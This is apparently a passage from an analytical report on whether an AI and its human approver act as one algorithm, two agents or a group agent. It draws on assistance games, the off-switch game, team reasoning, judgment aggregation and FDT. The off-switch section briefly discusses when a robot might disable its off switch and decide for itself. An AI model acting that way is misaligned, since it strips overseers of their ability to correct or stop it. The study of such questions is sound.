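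Later work has made such games easier to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needs exponentially less computation and no longer requires the human to be rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. It defines a best response as the assistant policy that earns the most reward given a fixed human policy. This fits the two-agent view well, since the assistant optimises only its own policy.

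Players can behave like a team without sharing a goal. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, considers a firm whose members split the value they produce equally, while each bears the cost of their own effort. No member cares about the others' costs. Yet their game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as one in which everyone maximises one member's share minus all the members' costs. Nobody in the firm has that goal, and it differs from the firm's total profit, which would include the whole value rather than one share. An observer who fitted a single objective to the behaviour of an AI and its manager could therefore wrongly conclude that they share it.

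### The off-switch game

So far the AI has had no way to act without approval. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), ask whether an AI that could bypass the human would have a reason not to. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

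Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the human with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 1. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5. For a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

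Δ = the smaller of E(U | U > 0) × Pr(U > 0) and E(−U | U < 0) × Pr(U < 0),

where U is the value of the action. The two quantities here are 5, the advantage over switching off, and 4, the advantage over acting at once, so Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

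The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If the human gives the wrong verdict with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 4/9. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also note that the human's verdict is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

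The off-switch game fits the single-planner description as well as it fits the two-agent one. Waiting is worth more than acting at once because the human's verdict tracks the value of the action. A meter, which is not an agent, would also make waiting worth 5 if it blocked the action exactly when the action was harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that their result fails if a chance event unrelated to U replaces the human. If the event allows the action with probability p, waiting is worth p × 1, which is never more than acting at once. But such an event fails because it carries no information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, which applies to one decision-maker consulting an instrument.

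Recent versions give the human more to do. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The off-switch game is the special case in which, among other conditions, the human always oversees. In that case, the AI allows oversight because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on the AI's side, as in the chair example, so the AI's request becomes a signal. If it asks only when a supplier's accounts look odd, the manager can infer from the request that they look odd. If it asks about every supplier, the manager learns nothing from being asked and must apply the same correction to good and bad cases. These models extend the game without overturning the 2016 result, but how each player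 interprets the other's rule matters more in them.

### When shared goals are not enough

In the off-switch game, the two players reach the best joint result if each chooses well at their own move. Teams cannot always rely on this. Suppose that, for a later order, the manager has time to check only one supplier's records before the proposal arrives, and cannot approve a contract with the other. The AI must draft its proposal without knowing which supplier the manager is checking. The company's savings, in thousands of dollars, are:

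| | Manager checks A | Manager checks B |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes A | 10 | 0 |
| AI proposes B | 0 | 6 |

A single planner would choose A for both. But suppose the AI and the manager have settled on B. If only one of them switches to A, the savings fall from $6,000 to nothing, so neither has a reason to switch alone. Both choosing B is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though they have identical goals and would both prefer that both choose A. Ui reports that Radner called such a combination "person-by-person maximal" to distinguish it from the best one.

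Radner also found conditions under which the two coincide. The main one is that the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions, which means roughly that a compromise between two plans is worth at least the average of the two. The A/B case fails this condition. If the AI and the manager each tossed a coin between A and B, they would save $4,000 on average, well below the $8,000 average of the two matching plans. Moving from B to A requires both players to switch, because savings fall if only one does.

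Standard game theory does not show that rational players would choose A, as *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) explains. Choosing A is best only for a player who expects the other to choose A, and the other is in the same position. The AI also cannot justify A by assuming that the manager is equally likely to check A or B, which would make A worth $5,000 and B worth $3,000. If that argument were sound, the manager could follow it too and would check A for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Making the players care more about each other does not help, because their payoffs are already the same.

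FDT helps only when the two choices depend on a common function. If the manager runs the same decision function as the AI, the AI compares $10,000 with $6,000 and chooses A, much as the twins choose to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the manager's choice does not depend on the AI's algorithm, the AI treats that choice as fixed. If the manager checks A with probability q, proposing A is worth 10q and proposing B is worth 6(1 − q), in thousands of dollars. The AI then proposes A only if q is above 3/8, so it will keep proposing B if the manager has always checked B.

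On the two-agent view, a simpler remedy is to let the players communicate. If the AI tells the manager that it will propose A, it has no reason to mislead, because it gains nothing from a mismatch. And if the manager can wait to see the proposal before choosing which records to check, the AI proposes A, the manager checks A, and the company saves $10,000. The usual order, proposal and then approval, therefore solves some coordination problems. These problems return when the manager must prepare in advance, or when the AI's developer and the company settle the two rules separately.

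Repetition may also help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) identifies two central challenges. The human and the assistant must coordinate on the joint optimum while learning separately, and the number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially. The paper proves that, for any learning algorithm a central planner could use and any the assistant uses, there is an algorithm for the human that limits how far the two fall short of the joint optimum. This is encouraging, but the guarantee depends on the human learning in the right way, and managers do not form their habits by choosing a learning algorithm.

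### Asking "What should we do?"

Game theorists call games like the A/B case Hi-Lo games. In experiments on them, the overwhelming majority of people choose the better option even when it has a neutral label. Theories of team reasoning aim to explain why this choice is rational. According to Gold and Sugden, a player who asks "What should I do?" gets no definite answer in such a game, but one who asks "What should we do?" looks for the best combination of actions, finds that it is A for both, and does their part.

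According to Gold and Sugden, this reasoning requires common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants to maximise the same payoff, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best. A member identifies with the group by thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. Common knowledge means that each member knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on. Dai's two copies do not meet the uniqueness condition. They earn money only by choosing differently, so two combinations are equally good, and team reasoning alone would not tell them which to use.

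The economist Michael Bacharach relaxed the condition that everyone identifies with the group. In his theory, each player identifies with the group with some probability ω, and those who do so choose the plan that is best for the group given that others may not. Suppose that an AI or manager who does not identify with the pair chooses B out of habit. If those who identify with the pair choose A, the pair saves an average of 10ω² + 6(1 − ω)² thousand dollars. If they choose B, it saves $6,000. Choosing A is better only if ω is above 3/4. Even a manager who is a team reasoner may therefore be right to stay with B if they doubt whether the AI is one too.

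Sugden's rival version of team reasoning requires more assurance. Players reason as a team only if they have reason to believe the others will too, and only if everyone stands to benefit. In later work, he also allows a team to follow a convention that is not the best available, provided each member does better than they could guarantee on their own. As Gold and Colman point out, this version no longer rules out the inferior equilibrium, so two team reasoners of this kind could go on choosing B.

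The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to team reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, where it recommends cooperating. In his view, payoffs already represent everything that governs a player's choice, so a rational player must defect, and anyone who cooperates is playing a game with different payoffs. Gold and Sugden answer that payoffs are always relative to a unit of agency, and that what a player wants as an individual may differ from what they want as a member of a pair. Binmore's objection has less force in the A/B case, because the better choice there depends on what the other player does, and adjusting the payoffs to reflect concern for the other player does not remove the problem.

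Another objection is that team reasoning can justify too much. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) notes that one can invent a team payoff to support any outcome that can't be made better for one player without making another worse off. This is a serious problem if the AI and the manager have different goals, because someone must then choose the team payoff. If their payoffs are identical, the obvious choice is the payoff they share.

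Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show identifying with a group to be instrumentally rational. Such an argument would have to assess the choice by somebody's goals, and so would already assume a unit of agency, either the individual or the group. Bacharach treats identification as a matter of psychology that depends on how a player frames the problem, and Sugden treats it as a choice that rationality does not require. On either account, the A/B payoffs do not require the AI or the manager to think of the pair as "we".

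Team reasoning is therefore awkward for the two-agent view. Gold and Sugden hold that one cannot reason instrumentally both as an individual agent and as part of a larger unit. If the AI and the manager both reason as a team, the pair is the unit of agency for that decision. Defenders of the two-agent view can rightly reply that each still does their own reasoning and reaches a conclusion about their own action, but a description in terms of individual goals alone would leave out why both chose A. An AI that scores combinations of proposal and approval rules by a shared payoff, and then carries out its own part, can reasonably be said to reason as a team. The manager must do so too, and each must know that the other does. Many managers don't know how their AI arrives at a proposal, so they cannot know whether it reasons as a team.

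## The view that the pair is a group agent

On the third view, an AI and its approver can form a group agent like a company or a court, with beliefs and goals that belong to the pair. A company or a court takes positions on many questions, acts on them for years, and may hold a position that some of its members reject. By contrast, two players who reason as a team about one decision may go back to being separate individuals once they have made it.

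FDT's formula needs one model of the world and one measure of value, which the single-algorithm view lacks and which treating the pair as a group agent would partly supply. But a group does not acquire coherent beliefs just because its members have them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that a wide class of procedures for combining members' judgments cannot guarantee coherence. They write about courts, committees and political parties, so applying their work to an AI and its approver extends it to a new case. In this case, it matters a good deal that the pair has only two members and that each can block the other.

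### What makes a system an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), has states that encode how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it meets all three. A robot or a company can meet them too, because the conditions do not mention what the agent is made of.

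List thinks that some groups are literally agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as a profit maximiser. List argues that if they cannot explain it as well without attributing goals to the firm, they have a provisional reason to believe that the firm has goals. Many groups fail this test. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, and neither is a group of workers on strike. The strikers cooperate and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers.

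It is doubtful whether the purchasing pair is a group agent. The AI's search for a low price and the manager's memory of a late delivery fully explain the $95,000 renewal without any goal belonging to the pair. A supplier who deals with the pair for years without learning who objected to what might still predict its decisions best by treating it as one thrifty but cautious buyer. But List's argument requires this treatment to be indispensable, and here it would only be convenient. List also takes successful interpretation to be evidence of agency, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that agency consists in it, so the supplier's success would count for more on Dennett's account.

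Some of the pair's shortcomings depend on where one draws its boundary. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representation, goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy. By autonomy they mean exercising the other capacities more or less without external control. An AI that cannot buy a chair without the manager's signature has little autonomy in buying chairs. The pair has more, because the signature is a step within the pair. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency, so counting the AI and the manager as agents does not rule out counting the pair as a third.

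### The discursive dilemma

A group that pursues a purpose has to keep its positions on different questions consistent. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending. Its members may vote however they like on that question alone, but the party's two earlier announcements bear on the answer. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will face such conflicts, and is bound to resolve them by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole rather than on its individual members.

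Majority voting can fail to do this even when every voter is rational. List and Pettit take an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
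| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority positions together contradict the law. The court can vote directly on liability and find the defendant not liable, or vote on the two premises and find the defendant liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' views on every question risks incoherence, and securing coherence means sometimes overruling them.

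They then prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They require the group's judgments to be complete, so that the group accepts either each proposition or its negation; consistent, so that it never accepts both; and deductively closed, so that it accepts whatever follows, among the propositions under consideration, from those it already accepts. No procedure always produces such judgments while meeting three further conditions:

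- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more that considers two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. It also holds if the compound proposition is "P or Q" or "if P then Q" (List 2009, *The theory of judgment aggregation*).

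The proof is short for a group of two. Suppose the AI accepts "P and Q" and the human accepts its negation. Each proposition has one supporter, so anonymity and systematicity require the pair to treat them alike. The pair must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

For a pair, the theorem adds little to the observation that its two members can disagree. List and Pettit acknowledge that ties alone rule out majority voting in groups of even size, but they stress that their result also holds for odd-sized groups, where complete and consistent judgments cannot produce ties. Anonymity is also an odd requirement for an AI and its approver, who have different jobs. The theorem is therefore not a strong reason to deny that a pair can be a group agent, though the results about vetoes are a more serious problem for that view.

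### Two faults and one warning

An approval procedure resembles a unanimity rule more than a majority vote, since nothing happens unless the AI proposes it and the human agrees. A unanimity rule satisfies all three of List and Pettit's conditions and produces consistent, deductively closed judgments. But it does not guarantee completeness, because the group has no position on anything its members disagree about. A larger group could require only a two-thirds majority, but in a group of two, any threshold above one half requires both members to agree.

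Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, show how little a group gains by giving up completeness. They require the group's judgments only to be deductively closed, and they assume universal domain, systematicity, and that the group adopts its members' judgments whenever all the members hold exactly the same ones. For propositions connected like those in the court case, the only procedures that meet these conditions are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it. For a pair, this means that either the AI decides everything, the human decides everything, or the pair accepts a proposition exactly when both do. Only the third rule treats the two equally, but unlike the others it doesn't always give an answer.

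Suppose an AI monitors a lift and an engineer must approve any warning to the building's tenants. A warning is due if and only if the lift has a worn brake or a faulty door lock. The AI believes that the brake is worn and the lock is fine. The engineer believes that the brake is fine and the lock is faulty. The AI proposes a warning and the engineer approves it. The pair's beliefs depend on how one counts a proposition that only one of them accepts.

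| | Fault A | Fault B | Warning due (A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | yes | no | yes |
| Engineer | no | yes | yes |
| Pair, if no joint assent means rejection | no | no | yes |
| Pair, if no joint assent means undecided | undecided | undecided | yes |

If the pair rejects every proposition that its members don't both accept, it is inconsistent, because it accepts that the lift has at least one of the faults but denies each one. If it leaves those propositions undecided, it is consistent but incomplete. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) draws the relevant distinction between not accepting a proposition and accepting its negation.

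The two interpretations lead to different behaviour. A pair that is undecided between two faults has a good reason to pay for an inspection, while one that has rejected both has no reason to inspect and cannot explain to the tenants why it warned them.

When the engineer rejects a proposal to replace the brake, the old brake stays in, even if the pair has not judged it sound. The first interpretation is tempting because the same thing would happen if the pair had concluded that the brake was fine. Dietrich and List mention a type of procedure, the oligarchy with a default, that has a similar fallback for beliefs. Whenever the oligarchs disagree about a proposition, the group adopts a preset answer, so its judgments are always complete. The fallback in an approval procedure settles only what happens after a rejection, so the pair may still have no belief about whether the brake is sound.

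Choosing a different default does not solve the problem as long as the warning needs both signatures. Suppose the pair must reach a yes or no on each fault, and its answer depends only on what the AI and the engineer each think about that fault. If the AI believes only in A and the engineer believes in neither fault, the engineer blocks the warning, so a consistent pair must reject A. If the engineer believes only in B and the AI believes in neither, the AI proposes no warning, so a consistent pair must reject B. In the original case, only the AI believes in A and only the engineer believes in B, so the pair must reject both faults, even though the two signatures commit it to the warning. This argument does not assume that the AI and the engineer count equally, or that the pair treats all propositions alike. It applies to any pair that forms its view of each premise separately and lets either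 member veto the conclusion.

### Ways to make the pair coherent

One remedy is a premise-based procedure, in which the pair decides whether each fault is present and issues a warning if it decides that at least one is. The pair's judgments cannot conflict, because it derives the warning from its judgments about the faults instead of voting on it separately.

The drawback is that the pair may reach a conclusion that neither member accepts. If the pair rejects any fault that the AI and the engineer don't both accept, it rejects A and B and sends no warning, although both members think one is due. List and Pettit describe a workplace in which the same thing happens under majority voting. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of three claims has majority support: the danger is serious, the device is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee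 rejects one of the claims, so all three oppose the purchase. Under a premise-based procedure, they would buy the device anyway.

The pair could instead divide the premises by expertise. If the AI has the final say on brakes and the engineer on locks, the pair accepts both faults and sends the warning. The pair then believes that the lift has two faults, although neither the AI nor the engineer believes this, but that may be an acceptable error for a safety system. A bigger drawback is that the engineer is no longer an approver, because if the AI alone believes the brake is worn, the warning goes out whatever the engineer thinks.

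Premise-based procedures also require agreement about which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, an engineer who has felt the lift shudder may be more confident that a warning is needed than that any particular diagnosis is right, and may infer from the need for a warning that there is some fault.

Another remedy is for the AI to submit complete reports. A report might state that the brake is worn, that the lock is fine and that a warning is due. If the engineer signs, the pair adopts the whole report; otherwise it adopts a standard report of no faults and no warning. The pair's judgments are then complete and consistent whenever the AI's are, because the standard report is also complete and consistent. This procedure has the same form as the pair function, with a report in place of an action.

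But coherence has drawbacks here too. An engineer who signs because a warning is due also commits the pair to a diagnosis that the engineer thinks is wrong about both faults, and a sound brake may be replaced. An engineer who signs only fully accurate reports will reject this one, and the pair will then hold that the lift is safe, which neither member believes. The pair's view of fault A also no longer depends only on its members' views of fault A. In List's terms, the group's attitudes depend on the members' attitudes holistically rather than proposition by proposition. List regards this as one reason why a group's agency may not reduce to its members'. A supporter of the group-agent view can therefore welcome the result, since an observer could not work out the pair's diagnosis by asking the AI and the engineer about each fault.

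Pairs often settle related questions weeks apart, and the order can affect what they decide. List's model of path-dependence describes groups that keep to earlier decisions when later ones would conflict with them. Suppose that the lift pair rejects anything that the AI and the engineer don't both accept. If it considers the brake, then the lock, then the warning, it rejects both faults and must therefore reject the warning. If it starts with the warning, it accepts the warning and then rejects whichever fault it considers next, so it must conclude that the lock is faulty if the brake comes next, or that the brake is worn if the lock does. List shows that path-dependence gives power to whoever sets the agenda. In an approval procedure that is usually the AI, which could lead the pair to either diagnosis without changing any of the engineer's views.

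The unanimity rule removes this power, because the order makes no difference if the pair leaves disagreements undecided. However, List warns that the rule gives every member a veto and is prone to stalemate. The AI and the engineer can reduce stalemates by sharing evidence, for example by comparing the brake's sensor log with the engineer's inspection notes. List and Pettit mention convergence through discussion as one way around their theorem. Convergence is valuable when it comes from better evidence. If the engineer merely learns to defer to the AI, the pair is still coherent, but the engineer contributes nothing to its decisions.

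### Whether the pair can keep its word

Coherence at one moment is not enough for group agency, since two strangers who happen to agree about everything are also coherent. Pettit's *How to tell if a group is an agent* looks for evidence in how a group deals with others. The group agents that people recognise can make contracts and commitments, and their members have to give the group an identity and integrity of its own.

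To make commitments, a group needs a way to speak with a single voice, either through an authorised spokesperson or through a procedure. It must then treat what it said as binding, and adapt its behaviour as its goals require. Suppose that the purchasing AI, with the manager's approval, writes to supplier A promising to order from A next quarter if A holds its price. A does so, but meanwhile supplier B offers a better price. If the AI proposes B because its instructions are to find the lowest quote, and the manager signs because the contract looks good, each has done the assigned job, but the pair has not treated its promise as binding. If the AI instead checks each draft against a log of past approvals, and the manager either honours the earlier promise or openly renegotiates it, supplier A has a better reason to treat the pair as one party.

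Even then, the supplier would probably say that the company made the promise. The contract binds the company, the company's money pays for the chairs, and the promise survives if the company replaces both the AI and the manager. The group agent may therefore be the company, and the pair only a part of it, like a purchasing department. The case for treating the pair itself as the agent is stronger when it doesn't belong to a larger organisation, as when a self-employed person runs a business with one AI agent and deals with customers under a trade name. But customers may still think they are dealing only with the owner.

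### Groups with AI members

Most theories of group agency assume human members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List suggests that human groups and AI systems differ less than they seem to. Agency can run on biological hardware (animals), electronic hardware (robots) or social hardware (companies), so a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose parts are people. List expects technology to blur these boundaries, so a partly electronic group agent seems possible in principle. But List mainly compares AI systems with groups of people, and notes that members' attitudes make up a group's attitudes, while designers and operators only causally influence an AI system's attitudes. An approver could be either a fellow member of a group with the AI or an outsider who operates it.

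In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work alongside humans as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and considers whether one could blame only a group made up of its human employees. Often the human employees would not form a group agent. A company's left-handed employees do not form one, because they have no goals or coordination apart from the rest of the company, and replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not change that. So the mixed group may be the only group agent present.

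This argument transfers only in part to an AI with one approver. Without the AI, the approver is still certainly an agent, and is therefore an alternative candidate for the role of decision-maker, whereas the mixed Boeing has no such alternative. Storrs-Fox holds that a mixed group is culpable for an action only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing it about, because current AI systems may have no grasp of moral matters. An approver who reads each proposal might fill that role, but one who signs without reading probably would not.

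*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further and argues that humans and AI systems can form "functional hybrid collective agents" without any shared consciousness. It proposes three criteria:

- Goal alignment: the components share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together.
- Functional complementarity: each contributes abilities that the other lacks, as when an AI finds patterns in medical images and a doctor weighs them against the patient's circumstances.
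- Stable interactivity: the components stay reliably coupled and keep recalibrating as conditions change.

The lift pair could meet all three criteria. The AI and the engineer share the goal of safe lifts, they have different evidence, and they may have worked together smoothly for years. Yet the pair might accept that the lift has a fault while rejecting each possible fault. According to the paper, a hybrid agent should have consistent beliefs and act coherently on its goals, and the paper cites List and Pettit's conditions for this. But the three criteria do not guarantee that consistency, so a pair that meets them also needs a suitable procedure for combining its judgments.

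### The human as the agent and the AI as an instrument

Critics can accept everything about judgment aggregation and still object that an AI is the wrong kind of thing to be a member of a group, just as a spreadsheet does not form a group with the accountant who uses it. The 2025 paper covers two versions of this objection. One is that functional criteria are too broad, because they would count notebooks and navigation devices as parts of an agent. The other is that an AI has no practical reason of its own, so the human is a subject and the AI is a tool. Its reply is that some contributions are part of a system's thinking while others only support it, and that collective agency requires stable integration, not shared experience.

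Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated form of agency, but exercise it in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. A human approver fits the role of supervisor. List also cites a 2019 article in which Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. If they are right, adding an AI to a group will not make the group morally responsible. The pair might still be an agent with beliefs and goals, since on List's account moral agency requires more than agency alone.

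Asking what the AI and its approver could each do alone can partly settle the dispute. If the engineer can send a warning whenever they see fit, with or without a proposal from the AI, then the AI's disagreement never prevents anything. The engineer's judgments determine the pair's, so the procedure is an oligarchy with one member, and the AI can be fully described as an adviser or instrument. If the engineer can act only on the AI's proposals, the AI can also veto a warning by not proposing it, and the outcome depends on two sets of judgments. That is a reason to doubt that the engineer alone is the agent, but it does not establish that the pair is one, because something can block the engineer's actions without forming a group agent with the engineer.

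### Coherent attitudes and the choice of a decision theory

If a pair overcomes all these difficulties, so that it has coherent beliefs and goals, keeps its commitments and acts as one party for years, it still need not have any particular decision theory. List's third condition requires only that an agent act in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs. Chai and Railton likewise describe the capacity for decision-making as the capacity to select behaviour by expected value "or other criteria".

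A pair can meet List's conditions whether it follows CDT, EDT or FDT, because these are rival accounts of how to act well on given beliefs and goals. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a pair that wants as much money as possible can take one box because that choice goes with the higher expected payoff, or take both because its choice cannot change what the boxes contain. It acts on its beliefs and its goal in either case.

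List and Pettit's framework also doesn't provide the probabilities and measures of value that these theories need to calculate expected utility, because its judgments are all-or-nothing. A group can judge that some probability is 99%, but combining its members' degrees of belief and strengths of desire is a separate problem.

The pair could put decision theory on its agenda and vote on whether one ought to follow CDT. It could not then coherently accept both that it ought to follow CDT and that it ought to take one box. But it could restore coherence by giving up either belief, and the theory of group agency provides no reason to give up one rather than the other.

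## What it means to suppose that the pair had chosen otherwise

Anyone who chooses by expected utility compares what would happen if they took each option, including the ones they end up not taking. If a single player takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it is fairly clear what it would mean for that player to have taken one. This is less clear for an AI and its approver, because the AI might have proposed something else, the human might have given a different verdict, or both.

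FDT adds a further difficulty, because it relies on logical counterfactuals, and a function's outputs could not have been different.

### Why FDT needs impossible suppositions

A follower of CDT who supposes she had chosen otherwise imagines something possible, since she could have taken one box instead of two. But FDT's logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles, which means they suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and consider the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning to be FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

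They consider a way around it, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has forecast the output of the function she really uses. To make the forecast match the choice she imagines, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as if her real function behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

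Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the algorithm had a different output. However, their formula relies on a graph for these answers, and they have no general method for constructing one.

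Ordinary logic is not enough to work out what would have happened if the pair had chosen otherwise, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines a version of UDT that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the algorithm selects this policy, the outcome is that one". The search starts with the best outcome and stops at the first policy for which it finds a proof. Suppose an algorithm could select High, Medium or Low, with outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, but is coded to always select Low. One can prove that it does not select Medium, and therefore that if it selects Medium, the outcome is worth 3, because a false "if" clause implies anything. The search may therefore identify Medium as the best policy, although High is better.

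This problem disappears when the procedure evaluates its own choices. If the procedure proved that it would not select some policy, it would conclude that the policy led to the best outcome and select it, contradicting the proof. As long as its logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof.

A pair can lose this protection if, for example, the purchasing AI uses the procedure to evaluate the pair's final actions while the manager always rejects contracts with supplier A. The AI can prove that the pair will not sign with A, so it can also prove that signing with A would have the best possible outcome. It proposes A, and the manager rejects the contract. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the AI's calculation determines only the proposal, not the final action.

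*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a simpler case, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, since the agent would get $5 and would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. A proof of the agent's statement therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough may find it and take the $5.

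Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions does not reliably help. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly, because it associates going right with damage. A purchasing pair could make a similar mistake. If the manager has only ever rejected contracts during a crisis, the company's records will make rejection look worse than it would be in an ordinary week.

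Soares and Fallenstein also point out that a graph for UDT must represent the agent's algorithm as a single node instead of a collection of parts. Nobody has a general method for getting to that node from a detailed description of transistors or neurons. Even for a single agent, the modeller has to find the right level of detail. Using one node for a pair also assumes that the AI and the human are one decision-maker, and it can leave out facts that affect how much the pair wins.

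### Newcomb's problem with an approver

This extension of Newcomb's problem was invented for this report. An AI and a human face the boxes together, and both want the pair to win as much money as possible. The AI proposes taking one box or two. The pair follows the proposal if the human approves it and takes both boxes if the human rejects it. As usual, box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is 99% accurate, expected one-boxing.

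It now matters whether the predictor models the whole pair or only the AI. If she models the pair, she fills box B when she expects the pair to end up taking only box B. If she models only the AI, she fills box B when she expects the AI to propose taking only box B.

| AI proposes | Human | Final action | Expected winnings if the predictor models the pair | Expected winnings if the predictor models only the proposal |
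|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Approves | One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Rejects | Both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | Approves | Both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | Rejects | Both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

There is one way for the pair to take one box and three ways for it to take both. If the predictor models the pair, this difference does not matter, because taking both is worth $11,000 in all three cases. The comparison is then the same as for a single player, which is a point in favour of treating the pair as one algorithm.

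If the predictor models only the AI's proposal, "the pair takes both boxes" has no single value until someone specifies which member of the pair behaved differently. If the AI proposes one box and the human refuses, box B is 99% likely to be full and the pair takes both boxes. That is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000. If the AI proposes two boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, and taking both is worth $11,000.

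The choice can also change which option looks better. Let r be the probability, on the supposition that the pair takes both boxes, that the AI proposed one box and the human refused. Taking both is then worth:

$11,000 + r × $980,000.

Taking both boxes is worth more than the $990,000 for taking one only if r is above 979/980, or about 99.9%. Taking one box therefore looks better unless the supposition attributes the difference almost entirely to the human. If it attributes all of the difference to the human, taking both looks better by $1,000.

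The other two theories avoid this problem. A follower of EDT can calculate r from ordinary probabilities. For example, if the AI proposes one box 90% of the time and the human independently rejects 10% of proposals, whatever they are, then the pair takes both boxes 19% of the time. The AI proposes one box and is rejected 9% of the time, so r is 9/19, and the expected payoff given that the pair takes both is about $475,000. A follower of CDT doesn't need r, because the contents of box B are already fixed and taking both brings $1,000 more however it comes about. FDT needs a value like r, but its formula doesn't provide one, because supposing that a function had a certain output is different from estimating how that output probably came about.

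The pair function does not settle what it means to suppose that the pair had chosen otherwise, either. Two pairs can have the same pair function, always taking both boxes, but reach that choice differently. In the first pair, the AI proposes taking both and the human approves. In the second, the AI proposes taking one and the human refuses. If the predictor models only proposals, the first pair wins $11,000 on average and the second wins $991,000. If the predictor instead models only whether the human would approve one-boxing, a pair that takes both wins $991,000 on average when the human would have approved but the AI proposed two, and $11,000 when the human would have refused.

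Even when the predictor models the whole pair, the AI may be unable to change the outcome. If the human always rejects one-boxing, the pair takes both boxes and wins $11,000 whatever the AI proposes. An outside judge can still say that the pair would have done better to take one box, but the AI cannot act on that advice.

If the human starts approving one-boxing but the AI still proposes taking both boxes, nothing changes. The AI's proposal rule and the human's approval rule must both change before the winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,000. This resembles the coordination problem in which the AI and the manager both choose supplier B because neither gains by switching alone. To suppose that the pair took one box is to assume, without explaining how, that they have solved this problem.

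### When the supposition is not impossible

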